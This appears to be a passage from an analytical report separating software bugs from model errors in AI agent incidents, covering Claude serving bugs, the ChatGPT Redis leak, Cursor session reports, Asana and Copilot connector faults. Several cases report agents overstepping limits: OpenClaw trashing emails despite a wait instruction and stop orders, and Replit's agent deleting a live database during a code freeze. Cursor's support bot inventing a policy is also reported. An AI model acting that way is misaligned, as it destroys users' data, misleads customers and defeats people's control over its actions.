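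Two deliberate changes in the same period made the cause of the problems harder to identify. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking had made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. On 16 April it added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in final answers. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from this instruction, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Both changes were poor trade-offs, but they were not bugs, because the software worked as its developers intended. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

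It is therefore impossible to say how much of the users' anger was due to the caching bug. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". But Anthropic was already investigating complaints in early March, about three weeks before the bug existed. The postmortem also came late. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, who pointed out that it appeared roughly seven weeks after the first of the changes.

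Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, from Claude Fable 5.1 onwards, the service accepts an old block of reasoning only if nothing before it has changed since the model wrote it. Otherwise, the service rejects the request with an error or drops the affected blocks, depending on which the developer has chosen. This check is meant to stop others from training rival models on Claude's reasoning, but the error can also alert developers to a harness that accidentally alters the history. If the developer has chosen to drop the blocks, they disappear without an error. The check might not have caught the April bug anyway, because the harness used a supported setting to delete the reasoning.

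### Three serving bugs in 2025

The model's answer can be wrong even when the harness sends a perfect context. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and in August and early September 2025 three bugs in its serving software lowered the quality of answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) is the company's account.

From 5 August, a routing bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The wrong servers gave worse answers, although McAllister does not explain why their configuration had this effect. Routing was also "sticky", so after one request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same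 conversation were likely to go there too.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect a large share of users because agents send so many requests. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one error if the errors are independent. Sticky routing made them less independent, which concentrated the bad answers on fewer users. The problem was much smaller on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

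A separate misconfiguration on the TPU servers, introduced on 25 August, corrupted the model's output. To produce each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. This put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

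The last bug, in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip), affected how the software picks the next token. Claude's software normally considers only the most probable tokens, taking just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Sorting all the probabilities is slow because the model is spread over many TPUs, so the software used an approximate method to find the top candidates. With some configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), this method returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

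Suppose a model writing a function gives "True" a probability of 0.90, "False" 0.06 and all other tokens a combined 0.04. If the software mistakenly drops "True" and rescales the rest, the probability of "False" rises to 0.06/0.10, or 60%, so the model will usually write "False". This error is harder to spot than a stray Thai character because the result is valid code.

An earlier workaround had kept the compiler bug hidden. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added the workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the steps could rank different tokens highest. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. Removing it exposed the compiler bug in the approximate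 method. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company diagnosed the problems gradually. The log listed two bugs on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September. The postmortem on 17 September described three bugs.

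Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because, according to McAllister, Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If the model writes a wrong token and then corrects itself, it can still pass the test, and the error does not affect its score. A bug that affects 0.8% of requests can also lower an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted answer is worthless, and a drop that small is easily lost in noise. Anthropic was also not running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, where the routing error occurred. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

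InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought ordinary testing could have done more. He noted that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs and did not check them automatically, and that Anthropic's main remedy was more evaluations. The criticism seems fair for the token-selection code, since an exact method gives a correct answer to compare against. It applies less well to the routing error, which arose from how live traffic reached the servers.

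A visible failure is easier to deal with than a silent one. In January 2026, mismatched server settings again sent traffic to the wrong places, but this time they overloaded part of the system and users got errors. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) puts the total disruption at about two hours over two days, whereas the silent routing bug of 2025 went on for a month before the first fix.

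### An instruction lost in a summary

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and an agent working through a large inbox can exceed that limit. Compaction frees up space by replacing older parts of the conversation with a shorter summary, usually written by a model. The agent then works from the summary, and its context no longer includes the details the summary left out.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her email. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process (Willison, 2026).

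The screenshot shows the agent running commands to move large numbers of emails to the trash, including everything from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept running the commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

Press accounts disagree about the damage. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, while Goldman (2026) writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The safest reading is probably that the agent moved hundreds of emails to the trash, because the commands in the screenshot trash messages. Email programs usually let people restore trashed messages for a while.

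The cause is less certain than the headlines suggest. Yue's posts are first-hand evidence of what she asked for and what the agent did, but her explanation is an inference. CoClaw, an unofficial site about the software, notes that there is no independent confirmation that compaction caused the loss. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested other instructions had encouraged the agent to act on its own, Yue replied that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed one. The agent later acknowledged that it had "violated" her instructions, but this does not confirm her explanation, because it could have drawn that conclusion from her complaints. Confirming it would require checking whether the summary still contained the instruction.

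Compaction also can't explain why the agent didn't obey the orders to stop, since Yue sent them while it was already deleting. The harness may have held her messages until the current run of commands finished, so the model didn't receive them in time. Or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot fits both explanations, but the first would be a fault in the harness and the second a model error.

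If Yue's explanation is right, it shows that an agent can recover less easily from a summary that drops a prohibition than from one that drops a fact. The agent can often look up a lost fact, such as a sender's name, but nothing in the inbox would lead it to look for a missing prohibition. The summary can describe the task accurately (sort old emails, keep those on the list) and still leave out the one sentence that made it safe. Weeks of testing on a small inbox could not reveal this, because a small inbox never triggered compaction.

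The missing sentence could be called a software bug or a model error, depending partly on how one defines a bug. If a model wrote the summary, leaving the sentence out was a model error. But the harness replaced the user's own words with a paraphrase when it could have copied her instructions unchanged. A careful person who had only the summary might also have started deleting emails, though probably not hundreds without checking, and would have stopped on reading "Do not do that".

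### Worse answers and harmful actions

The OpenClaw case is the only one with documented harm from an agent's action. The agent could delete emails without anyone's approval, and the instruction to wait existed only as a sentence in its context.

The April bug affected an agent that edits files and runs commands, so the agent acted on its poor decisions. However, developers can review a coding agent's changes and undo them before anyone relies on them, and Anthropic reports no lost data. Fortune reported that cybersecurity professionals warned the decline in code quality could be dangerous, but their warning doesn't show that it caused harm. By the counterfactual test, the wasted usage was a pure bug, because resending a changed history adds the same usage whatever the model decides. The poor decisions were probably hybrid failures in part, because a careful programmer without notes would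 have reread the code before removing a function that looked redundant, and so would have made fewer mistakes, though more slowly.

The corrupted tokens of 2025 fit the test less neatly. The fault came after the model's calculation, so a careful person in the model's place would also have had their words changed. In a chat reply, that makes it purely a software bug. In an agent, the wrong token goes back into the context, and the outcome depends on whether the model detects it. Claude often did, which limited the harm. But recovery requires another step, and a wrong character in a command that deletes a folder takes effect before the model can correct it. McAllister mentions no such case, and in 2025 people still read most of what Claude produced before relying on it.

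## Session mix-ups that put one person's data in another's context

Software that serves many people at once has to match each reply to the request that caused it. If it mismatches them, one person receives another's data. The best-documented case at an AI company is a leak from ChatGPT in March 2023, when people used the product mostly for conversation and it took few actions.

### A reply left on a shared connection

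ChatGPT's servers cached user details in Redis, a fast database. They reached Redis through a shared pool of connections, and when one request finished with a connection, another reused it. According to OpenAI, each connection behaved like two queues, where the server put a request into the first and took the next reply from the second.

The bug appeared when the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply. Suppose the server handles Alice, Ben and Chloe in turn on one connection, and Alice closes the page at the wrong moment:

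| Step | Replies in the queue, oldest first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The server asks for Alice's details, then cancels | Alice's | Nobody collects the reply |
| The server asks for Ben's details | Alice's, Ben's | Ben gets Alice's details |
| The server asks for Chloe's details | Ben's, Chloe's | Chloe gets Ben's details |

Only the order of the queue linked a reply to its request, so one uncollected reply caused every later reply to go to the wrong request. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), calls this an "off-by-one" error.

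At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Most of the resulting mismatches ended in a server error, so the user had to try again. But sometimes the stray data had the type the code expected. A program that requests a user's details will fail if it receives a number, but not if it receives another user's details.

Some people saw the titles of a stranger's conversations, and possibly the first message of a newly started conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their cards. OpenAI believes very few people's data reached someone else, because a stranger would have had to open a particular account page or a misdirected confirmation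 email.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, sent a patch to the maintainers of the Redis library, and added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. In the example, the server would compare the account on the record with Ben's account and reject Alice's details. Such a check works whatever caused the mismatch, which was useful here because the library's first fix was incomplete. Gentoo, a Linux project that tracks security bugs, notes that the fix covered cancelled batches of commands but not cancelled single commands, which needed a second vulnerability record. A short test program on GitHub cancels a request and then requests other values. With version 4.5.3 of the library, which contained the first fix, the program kept using the connection that held the unread reply.

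The language model played no part in the leak. An online shop with the same cache and library would have leaked its customers' details in the same way. A better model would not have prevented the leak, so it counts as a pure bug under the counterfactual test.

### If an agent receives the stray reply

A person who sees a stranger's conversation titles usually realises something is wrong, but an agent might not, and it can act on the data it receives. No company has confirmed an agent doing this in any of the incidents below, so what follows is inferred from the 2023 mechanism.

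Suppose the calendar service behind the consultant's office assistant has the same bug. She asks the assistant to move her Tuesday meeting and tell the client, and the service returns the calendar of a lawyer at another firm. The lawyer has one meeting on Tuesday, with a named client, so the result fits the request. The assistant uses the consultant's access token, so it can't move the lawyer's meeting if the service checks permissions properly. But it can still email the lawyer's client from the consultant's account, and the client then learns that a stranger knows about a confidential meeting. This would be a hybrid failure, because a careful person would have asked the consultant about a client she had never mentioned.

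Data types happened to limit the 2023 leak, but they would also protect an agent's users less. Most mismatches in that leak caused an error because the code expected a different type of data. Much of what an agent reads is ordinary text, and one person's text has the same type as another's, so a mix-up may not cause an error.

Agents with long-term memory could keep the stray data even after engineers repair the connection. If the assistant saves a note that the consultant represents the lawyer's client, the note will still be there next month. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related fault, studied by Mudgal and colleagues under the name MemLeak, in which a search of a pooled memory store returns another user's entries. In experiments with synthetic users, each of three remedies prevented this: separate stores, a filter on the owner recorded with each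 entry, and an ownership check on whatever the search returned. The last closely resembles OpenAI's 2023 check. None would catch the note about the lawyer's client, because the assistant wrote it during the consultant's session and the store would list the consultant as its owner.

Shared memory can also reveal one person's work to another when the software works as designed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that serves a whole research group. The agent learns one scientist's methods for crystallography experiments, writes them into a shared "playbook", and later summarises them for a colleague who asks what the group is doing. The summary reveals an unpublished line of research because the system was not designed to record which notes were private.

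A mix-up could also happen when the service returns the model's response. If the service sends Ben a tool call that the model wrote for Alice, Ben's harness will run her command on his computer. So far this is only a software bug, because the model answered Alice correctly. On the next turn, though, Ben's harness resends the history with Alice's command in it, as though the model had chosen it for Ben. The model has no memory between requests, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, so it can't tell that it didn't choose the command for Ben, and it may carry on with Alice's task.

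The nearest real example involved Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and stayed within one person's account. In *Agent Context Isolation Seems to Break During Skill Usage*, a user of a late May 2026 version describes asking the agent to review a proposed code change on GitHub. The agent posted the review there, then replied in a thread on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The thread belonged to a different chat with the agent, and the user hadn't mentioned it in this one. The user had approved posting when the agent asked, presumably with only GitHub in mind.

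Cursor's staff thought the message had probably gone to the wrong place through a combination of two things. Chats in the same window share some context, which Cursor regards as expected behaviour, and the user's own review workflow may have posted to any Slack thread it could find. They also suggested that the workflow might have saved the thread's address in a file during an earlier run. They asked for request IDs to check, but the discussion ends without an answer, so it is unknown how much the editor, the workflow and the model each contributed.

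### Strange text from the same user's other work

In 2026, many users reported that a coding agent had started writing about someone else's project. Such text could come from another user's session or from the same user's other work, or the model could have made it up. Users tend to suspect a leak because it is the most alarming possibility and the text looks the same in each case.

The second explanation is the easiest to confirm. In *Someone's session output into my computer*, a Cursor user asked about an AI function and got an answer about a file converter that the user had never mentioned in that chat. Cursor's staff pointed out that the screenshot showed the converter's folder on the user's own drive. The user had apparently opened a parent folder containing several projects, all of which the agent could search.

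Another user found that a new chat about planning a web page drew on documents from a different, active chat. In *Context is leaking between chats*, Cursor's staff looked up the request and found that the editor had added a list of recently viewed files to the prompt, and that the model had selected one as relevant and read it. The staff had checked two of the same user's earlier chats and found that neither one's messages appeared in the other's prompt. They described the chats as "conversation-isolated, but not workspace-isolated", and called the sharing a design decision.

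No stranger's data was involved, but the user said the mixing nearly halted progress on several parallel tasks. The recommended remedy is to use a separate window for each task. In *Content pollution between concurrent chats*, yaakov_fg objected that Cursor would not open the same project in two windows, and Cursor's staff said they were working on better isolation. *Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a more harmful case in which an agent asked to change one project overwrote files and ran commands in another. Google has not confirmed the report in that thread.

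### Invented projects and real ones

Three reports about Cursor show why it is harder to tell whether a project belongs to a stranger or is invented. In all three, the user had chosen "Auto", which lets Cursor pick the model.

In the first, *Cross-session content leakage*, a Windows user running a March 2026 version of Cursor asked about a serial port. The response contained Mac file paths, terminal output and error logs from an unfamiliar project, and the agent ran some of the commands in it on the user's machine. Cursor's staff said they had traced the request to one user on one host, with no other session mixed in. They attributed the fault to a known problem with the model "Auto" had selected. They also argued that a real leak would have produced real files, whereas every unfamiliar path had returned "File not found".

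The argument from missing files is weak. If a stranger's text had entered the model's context, the model would have tried to open the stranger's files, and the harness would have looked for them on this user's computer and not found them. Leaked text and invented text would therefore produce the same error message, so the message doesn't help distinguish them. It is evidence only against a more serious fault, in which the agent gained access to the stranger's disk.

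The trace of the request is better evidence, but only if the logs include the text that the model received and the text that it produced. A log that recorded only which account made each request would have looked normal in March 2023, since the server really was requesting Ben's details on Ben's behalf. Cursor can evidently read prompts in some cases, because its staff found the list of recently viewed files that way. It is not clear from their reply whether they read this one.

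The second report, *Foreign code in agent response*, came from a user running a June 2026 version. Partway through, an answer about a web form turned into a tutorial for a finance app built with different tools. Cursor's staff found only the user's own account in the session's logs and called the text generic template code. The user, who had often seen models make things up, disagreed and compared the experience to "phone wiretapping". Here the content favours Cursor's explanation, because the tutorial contained nothing private and a model would have been trained on many tutorials for made-up apps.

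The third is more difficult. In *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, canardleteer describes using a July 2026 version of Cursor's command-line agent on a Rust programming project on a Linux machine. The agent ran tests, edited two files and read a third. Then, with no new message from the user, it tried to open a file under "/Users/pcy", a Mac home folder. It searched for related files there, tried both an iCloud folder with a Chinese name and a Windows drive, and finally wrote a design document in Chinese for a web shop.

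Cursor's staff replied that the model had made this up and that no data had leaked. At that point canardleteer hadn't posted a conversation ID, and the staff suggested sending one if the problem happened again. canardleteer then published the full sequence of tool calls, which shows that the strange path first appeared in a request from the model, not in a tool result, and that there had been no web search. This rules out a tool result as the source, but the fault could still have been in the servers that build the prompt or return the model's response, because the published record doesn't cover them.

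The user had also questioned the model, which replied that details such as the name "pcy" were "oddly specific for pure invention". This reply adds little evidence, because the model had no access to the servers and had only the text to go on. Models can make up specific names and paths, as Cursor's staff said. The mixture of paths counts somewhat against a leak. One stranger's session would rarely contain files from both a Mac and a Windows drive, so a leak would probably have needed two strangers or an unusual project. The Chinese text doesn't prove a leak either, since Anthropic's 2025 serving bug put Chinese characters into English answers without exposing anyone else's data.

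Cursor opened a ticket, but canardleteer was still waiting for a result when the public discussion ended. Another person in the thread claimed to see other people's prompts and said that the agent had changed a remote code repository without permission. Staff asked for a request ID, but none appears in the thread. It seems most likely that the model made up what canardleteer saw, but nobody has shown this publicly.

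The shared "Auto" setting fits Cursor's account of one unreliable model, but it also fits a fault in the servers or routing used for that model. Switching to another model would fix either problem, so a successful switch wouldn't show which one was the cause.

### Evidence that would settle a report

The most informative step is to search other customers' requests from the same minutes for an unusual string from the stray text, such as "chaowu-uniapp", the project name in canardleteer's case. If live data leaked, the string should also appear in the session it came from. Finding it there would be very strong evidence of a leak, while finding nothing in complete logs would nearly exclude this kind of leak. Only the provider can do this search, and only if it has kept the text. Cursor's staff ask users to turn off privacy mode before they recreate a fault, and canardleteer had data sharing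 switched off, so the users most concerned about a leak may leave the least evidence.

The main tests give different results under each explanation:

| Test | Leak between users | Same user's other work | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the detail on the user's disk and in their other chats | Absent | Present | Usually absent |
| Try to open the file paths | They fail | They usually work | They fail |
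| Search other customers' requests from the same minutes | Match | No match | No match, except for common phrases |
| Read the exact prompt that the model received | Stray text present, unless the fault came after the model | Stray text or a pointer to it present | Stray text absent |
| Ask the apparent owner about a private detail | Confirmed | The owner is the same user | No such owner, or the detail was public |

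The last test needs care because a model can repeat real text from its training data. A real name and folder from a public code repository could have come from there, so they wouldn't prove a mix-up. A better test uses a detail that was never public and is newer than the model's training, such as a file created that morning.

If the stray text is missing from the prompt, engineers still have to compare the model's original output with what the user received. A difference would suggest that responses were swapped on the way back to users. Engineers can also rerun the saved prompt many times on an isolated server. If the model again produces text about the same sort of unrelated project, other customers' traffic can't be the cause. If it never does, the test is less informative, because the error may be rare. The 2023 bug was easier to demonstrate because a few lines of code could trigger it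 on demand.

The same evidence is needed to classify the failure. It is a hybrid if a stranger's text entered the context and the agent ran commands because of it, and a model error if the model invented the text. In the March case, Cursor's staff accepted that an agent running made-up commands was a problem whatever their source, and recorded it separately. The strange commands in the sequence canardleteer published only read and searched. A deletion command would have been more serious if its path happened to exist, even if the model had invented the path.

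### The Claude reports of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, Anthropic's status page reported "elevated errors on many Claude models" from about 15:19 to 18:28 UTC. During those hours, several people using Claude through its API said they had received answers to other people's prompts. *AI API security* (2026), an article published that day by the security company cside, judged the reports consistent with a leak between customers but noted that Anthropic had not confirmed one. cside sells software that monitors web pages, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It declined to reprint the screenshots because they might contain another customer's data.

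*突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话* (2026), a Chinese press report published by 新智元 on 7 June, describes a screenshot of Claude writing an article about sport in Colombia for a user who hadn't asked for it. By then Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied claims that users were receiving other people's conversations. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*, the company's official report did not mention any exposure of customer data. WeaselsWin's *Claude Code AI Assistant Reportedly Shows Other Users' Responses in Sessions* summarises similar complaints from Hacker News and Reddit users, who were unsure whether a cache was to blame.

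Several people saw the same thing during a known fault in the service, which makes isolated inventions less likely but does not prove a leak. A fault can also damage or empty a prompt before it reaches the model, and a model that receives an empty prompt will often write a fluent answer to a question that nobody asked. The user would then see an article about Colombian sport even though no other customer had requested one. That would be a software fault combined with an invention by the model, without any leak. Searching that afternoon's requests for the article could show which happened, but Anthropic has published no such result in these accounts, so a leak remains possible but unconfirmed.

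The 2023 leak is still the only confirmed one of this kind in ChatGPT. The same 新智元 article also describes an OpenAI fault on 5 June 2026, but OpenAI said it had wrongly suspended some accounts. Locking people out of their own data is a different problem from showing it to others.

### The login policy that did not exist

A session fault can cause a model to make an error even when it doesn't put one person's data in another's context. In April 2025, programmers who used Cursor on several computers found that it kept logging them out. One of them, posting on Reddit as BrokenToasterOven, reported that logging in on one machine immediately ended the session on any other.

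The user emailed Cursor's support address and soon received an answer from "Sam", an AI support agent. The email, quoted by eWeek, said that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam had invented this policy. According to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the answer sounded so official that the user did not suspect a machine had written it. Other readers on Reddit took it as confirmation that Cursor had changed its terms. Many programmers switch between a desktop and a laptop every day, and Fortune reports that some said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

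Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy." NDTV's *AI Gone Wild* quotes the rest of his explanation, in which he said that Cursor had released a change to make sessions more secure and was investigating whether it had caused the logouts. His reply establishes that the policy did not exist, but it gives only a suspected cause for the logouts.

The support agent had a message saying that logging in on one machine consistently ended the session on another. A one-device limit would produce exactly that pattern, and some software companies impose one, which probably made the policy easy to invent. If nobody had yet told the agent about the fault, a policy was the most coherent explanation available to it. This is an inference, because Cursor has not published the agent's instructions or the documents it could consult. A careful support worker would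 have looked for the policy, failed to find it, and asked an engineer or replied that the cause was unknown.

The counterfactual test shows fairly clearly that this was a hybrid failure. Without the session fault, nobody would have written to ask about logouts, and the support agent would have had no reason to invent this policy. Without the invented policy, users would still have had to log in repeatedly, and a few might have left, but they would have been waiting for a repair instead of believing that Cursor had permanently withdrawn something they relied on. Nobody has published a count of the cancellations, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists them only as reported, so it is uncertain how many more users cancelled because of the invented policy.

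Cursor made things worse by having the agent sign its emails with a human name, and readers treated its answer as a statement from staff. Labeling the reply as machine-written might have led BrokenToasterOven to ask for a second opinion before posting it, though the label would not have corrected the false policy.

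## Connector and permission errors that widen what a wrong decision can do

The agent that made up a login policy for Cursor did its damage with one email. An equally bad decision does far more damage when the agent can delete a company's database. The difference is the agent's permissions, which people and conventional code set, often long before the agent runs.

### How a connector gets its permissions

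Suppose the consultant connects her office assistant to the project-management service where her firm keeps its client work. Her browser opens the service's login page, which requests permission for the assistant to read her projects and edit her tasks. When she consents, the service issues an access token, a long string of characters that the connector attaches to every later request. The token is used in place of her password, and most services accept it from anyone who sends it. Each token has a scope, which sets which actions it allows and on which parts of the account.

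A token's scope limits what a request can do, but not whose data it can touch. Even when a token can read tasks, the server must check that each task belongs to the caller's organisation and refuse access if it doesn't. This check can be a single condition in a database query, such as the second condition in "find tasks that contain 'launch' and belong to organisation 417". If a programmer leaves out the organisation condition, the query still runs and returns well-formed tasks from every customer.

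The consent page may list more permissions than the work needs, or describe them so vaguely that nobody notices the excess. The token may end up in a file that other programs can read, or it may grant more access than its owner believes. These faults widen the agent's access within the user's own account, whereas a missing ownership check gives it access to other customers' accounts.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists four levels of access at Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. The broadest token covers everything in an account. Narrower ones cover one workspace or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment, such as the staging copy that engineers use for trials. Outside apps can instead use OAuth, a standard that lets the user grant specific permissions.

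A missing ownership check can go unnoticed for years on an ordinary website because people mostly follow links to their own organisation's projects and rarely send a request that the check would have refused. An agent can also reach projects without links, through keyword searches, long lists and identifiers it finds in old messages. These requests may run through code that the website's pages seldom use.

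Agents also send more requests than people do. If each request has an independent probability p of returning another customer's data, the chance of at least one such result in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 500, a person who makes 10 searches in a day has a 2% chance of receiving another customer's data, and an agent that makes 300 has a 45% chance. These numbers are invented, and the formula overstates the difference if the fault appears only with certain queries that the agent repeats. But an agent could easily trigger a fault on its first day that is too rare for a human tester to find in a week.

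### Five weeks of exposure at Asana

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could connect AI assistants to their projects. On 4 June it found that the server could expose one organisation's data to users in another. Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), the bug seems to have been there since the release, which makes the exposure about five weeks long. Asana notified customers on 16 June, and Mashable (2025) reports that the server was running again the next day.

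Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected. The data at risk included task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files. There was no attack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

Asana has not publicly described the fault in the code, and it promised a formal postmortem only to customers who asked for one. It warned only the organisations with at least one user of the MCP server, and offered them lists of those users whose data others might have read. A server that never checked ownership would have endangered every organisation that used Asana, including those that had never connected an assistant, so the fault may not have been a missing ownership check. The limited warning fits a fault in something that held data for MCP users in particular,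 such as a shared cache or a mixed-up session. It would also fit a server that checked ownership but sometimes against the wrong user.

The stated limit on the leak is hard to interpret for the same reason. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the exposure was limited to "each user's access scope". If this means the scope of the person whose data leaked, a director with access to every project would have exposed much more than a trainee. If it means the scope of the person who received the data, it's unclear how another company's files could have been within it.

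As in the ChatGPT leak of 2023, a better model would probably not have prevented the exposure, but the model may have affected what happened to the data afterwards. An assistant can read a stranger's task and use it in a summary without showing its user the source. Asana evidently considered this, because it asked customers to review information generated by their AI tools as well as their access logs. Since users may not notice a stranger's data in a summary, the lack of reported sightings is weaker evidence than it would be for a website, where a person would have seen the stranger's page.

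### Confidential emails in Copilot's answers

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat searches a user's work email and documents to answer questions about them. Companies can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps items with that label out of Copilot's answers. The policy restricts only Copilot, so the user can still open the email.

In early 2026 the rule stopped working for two folders. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft told customers on 3 February in advisory CW1226324 that a "code issue" allowed Copilot to pick up labelled messages in Sent Items and Drafts. The bug did not affect inboxes, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the threads they reply to, and so other people's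 emails.

It is unclear when the fault began. The Stack, which saw a log of Microsoft's alerts, reports that the company found the fault and began to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the problem. A week later, Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January. Office365ITPros takes that as the day customers first complained, which would make the fault older. The Stack thinks it could be the day an update broke the rule. On 19 February, Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout of the fix. The first alert had described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which may be why hardly anyone noticed it for two weeks.

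Microsoft later stressed that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". That is fair about the permissions, but customers had set the policy for a different purpose. Suppose a manager asks Copilot for a project update to send to a supplier, and the answer includes the highest price her firm would pay, taken from a confidential draft. She was allowed to read the draft, but the price now appears without the label that would have warned her. No such case is on record. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations.

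Copilot's model summarised what the search software gave it, as it was supposed to. A careful person might have hesitated if the label was visible in the text, but a DLP policy is meant to take that judgement away from the model. After the fix arrived, Office365ITPros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The working policy therefore hides a message's contents but not its existence. Office365ITPros thought that testing the Sent Items folder before release would have been easy, and that seems right, since confidential mail ends up there whenever someone sends it.

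### What bug reports reveal about connectors

Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, studied how connectors fail in general. They took closed bug reports from 279 open-source projects that provide MCP servers and used language models and clustering to narrow 3,282 bugs to 407 that concerned MCP itself. Two of the researchers then labelled those reports by hand, setting aside 24 whose cause they could not establish. They gave the rest 419 labels, because some reports described more than one fault.

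| Where the fault lies | Labels | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | 133 | 31.7 |
| Between the server and the application that hosts the agent | 120 | 28.6 |
| The server's own setup | 115 | 27.5 |
| Documentation | 29 | 6.9 |
| General programming | 22 | 5.3 |

Most of these faults, such as a missing package, a wrong file path, or a server and an application that expect different message formats, would stop an agent from working at all. Permission faults make up 5% of the total, with 11 labels for tool authorisation, 8 for tool authentication (proving who the caller is), and 2 for data leaking between sessions.

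In the researchers' survey of 41 practitioners, by contrast, about 38% of those who answered had encountered a fault in tool authentication, 21% one in authorisation and 20% one in session isolation. Authentication faults also took more effort to repair than any other type in the survey.

Bug reports probably undercount the dangerous faults. Users complain when a service wrongly refuses a tool, because their work stops, but they have no reason to file a report when a service wrongly accepts one and everything works. People who do notice a security hole often tell the maintainers privately. The 11 authorisation labels also mix tools that had too little access with tools that had too much, so they don't show how many faults widened an agent's reach. The sample covers open-source servers written with MCP's Python library, not commercial services like Asana's. The study is good evidence that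 connector configuration often goes wrong, but it offers very little evidence of how often those errors grant too much access.

### Replit's shared database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business site SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform where people create software by instructing an agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and the agent deleted his live database during it. The agent had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025), and wrote afterwards that it had "panicked". Like the OpenClaw agent's admission, that remark is weak evidence of the cause.

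The agent had access to live records because Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports. Developers routinely wipe test databases and rebuild them in a few minutes. Replit had no separate test database, so the same kind of command destroyed the data that Lemkin's application depended on.

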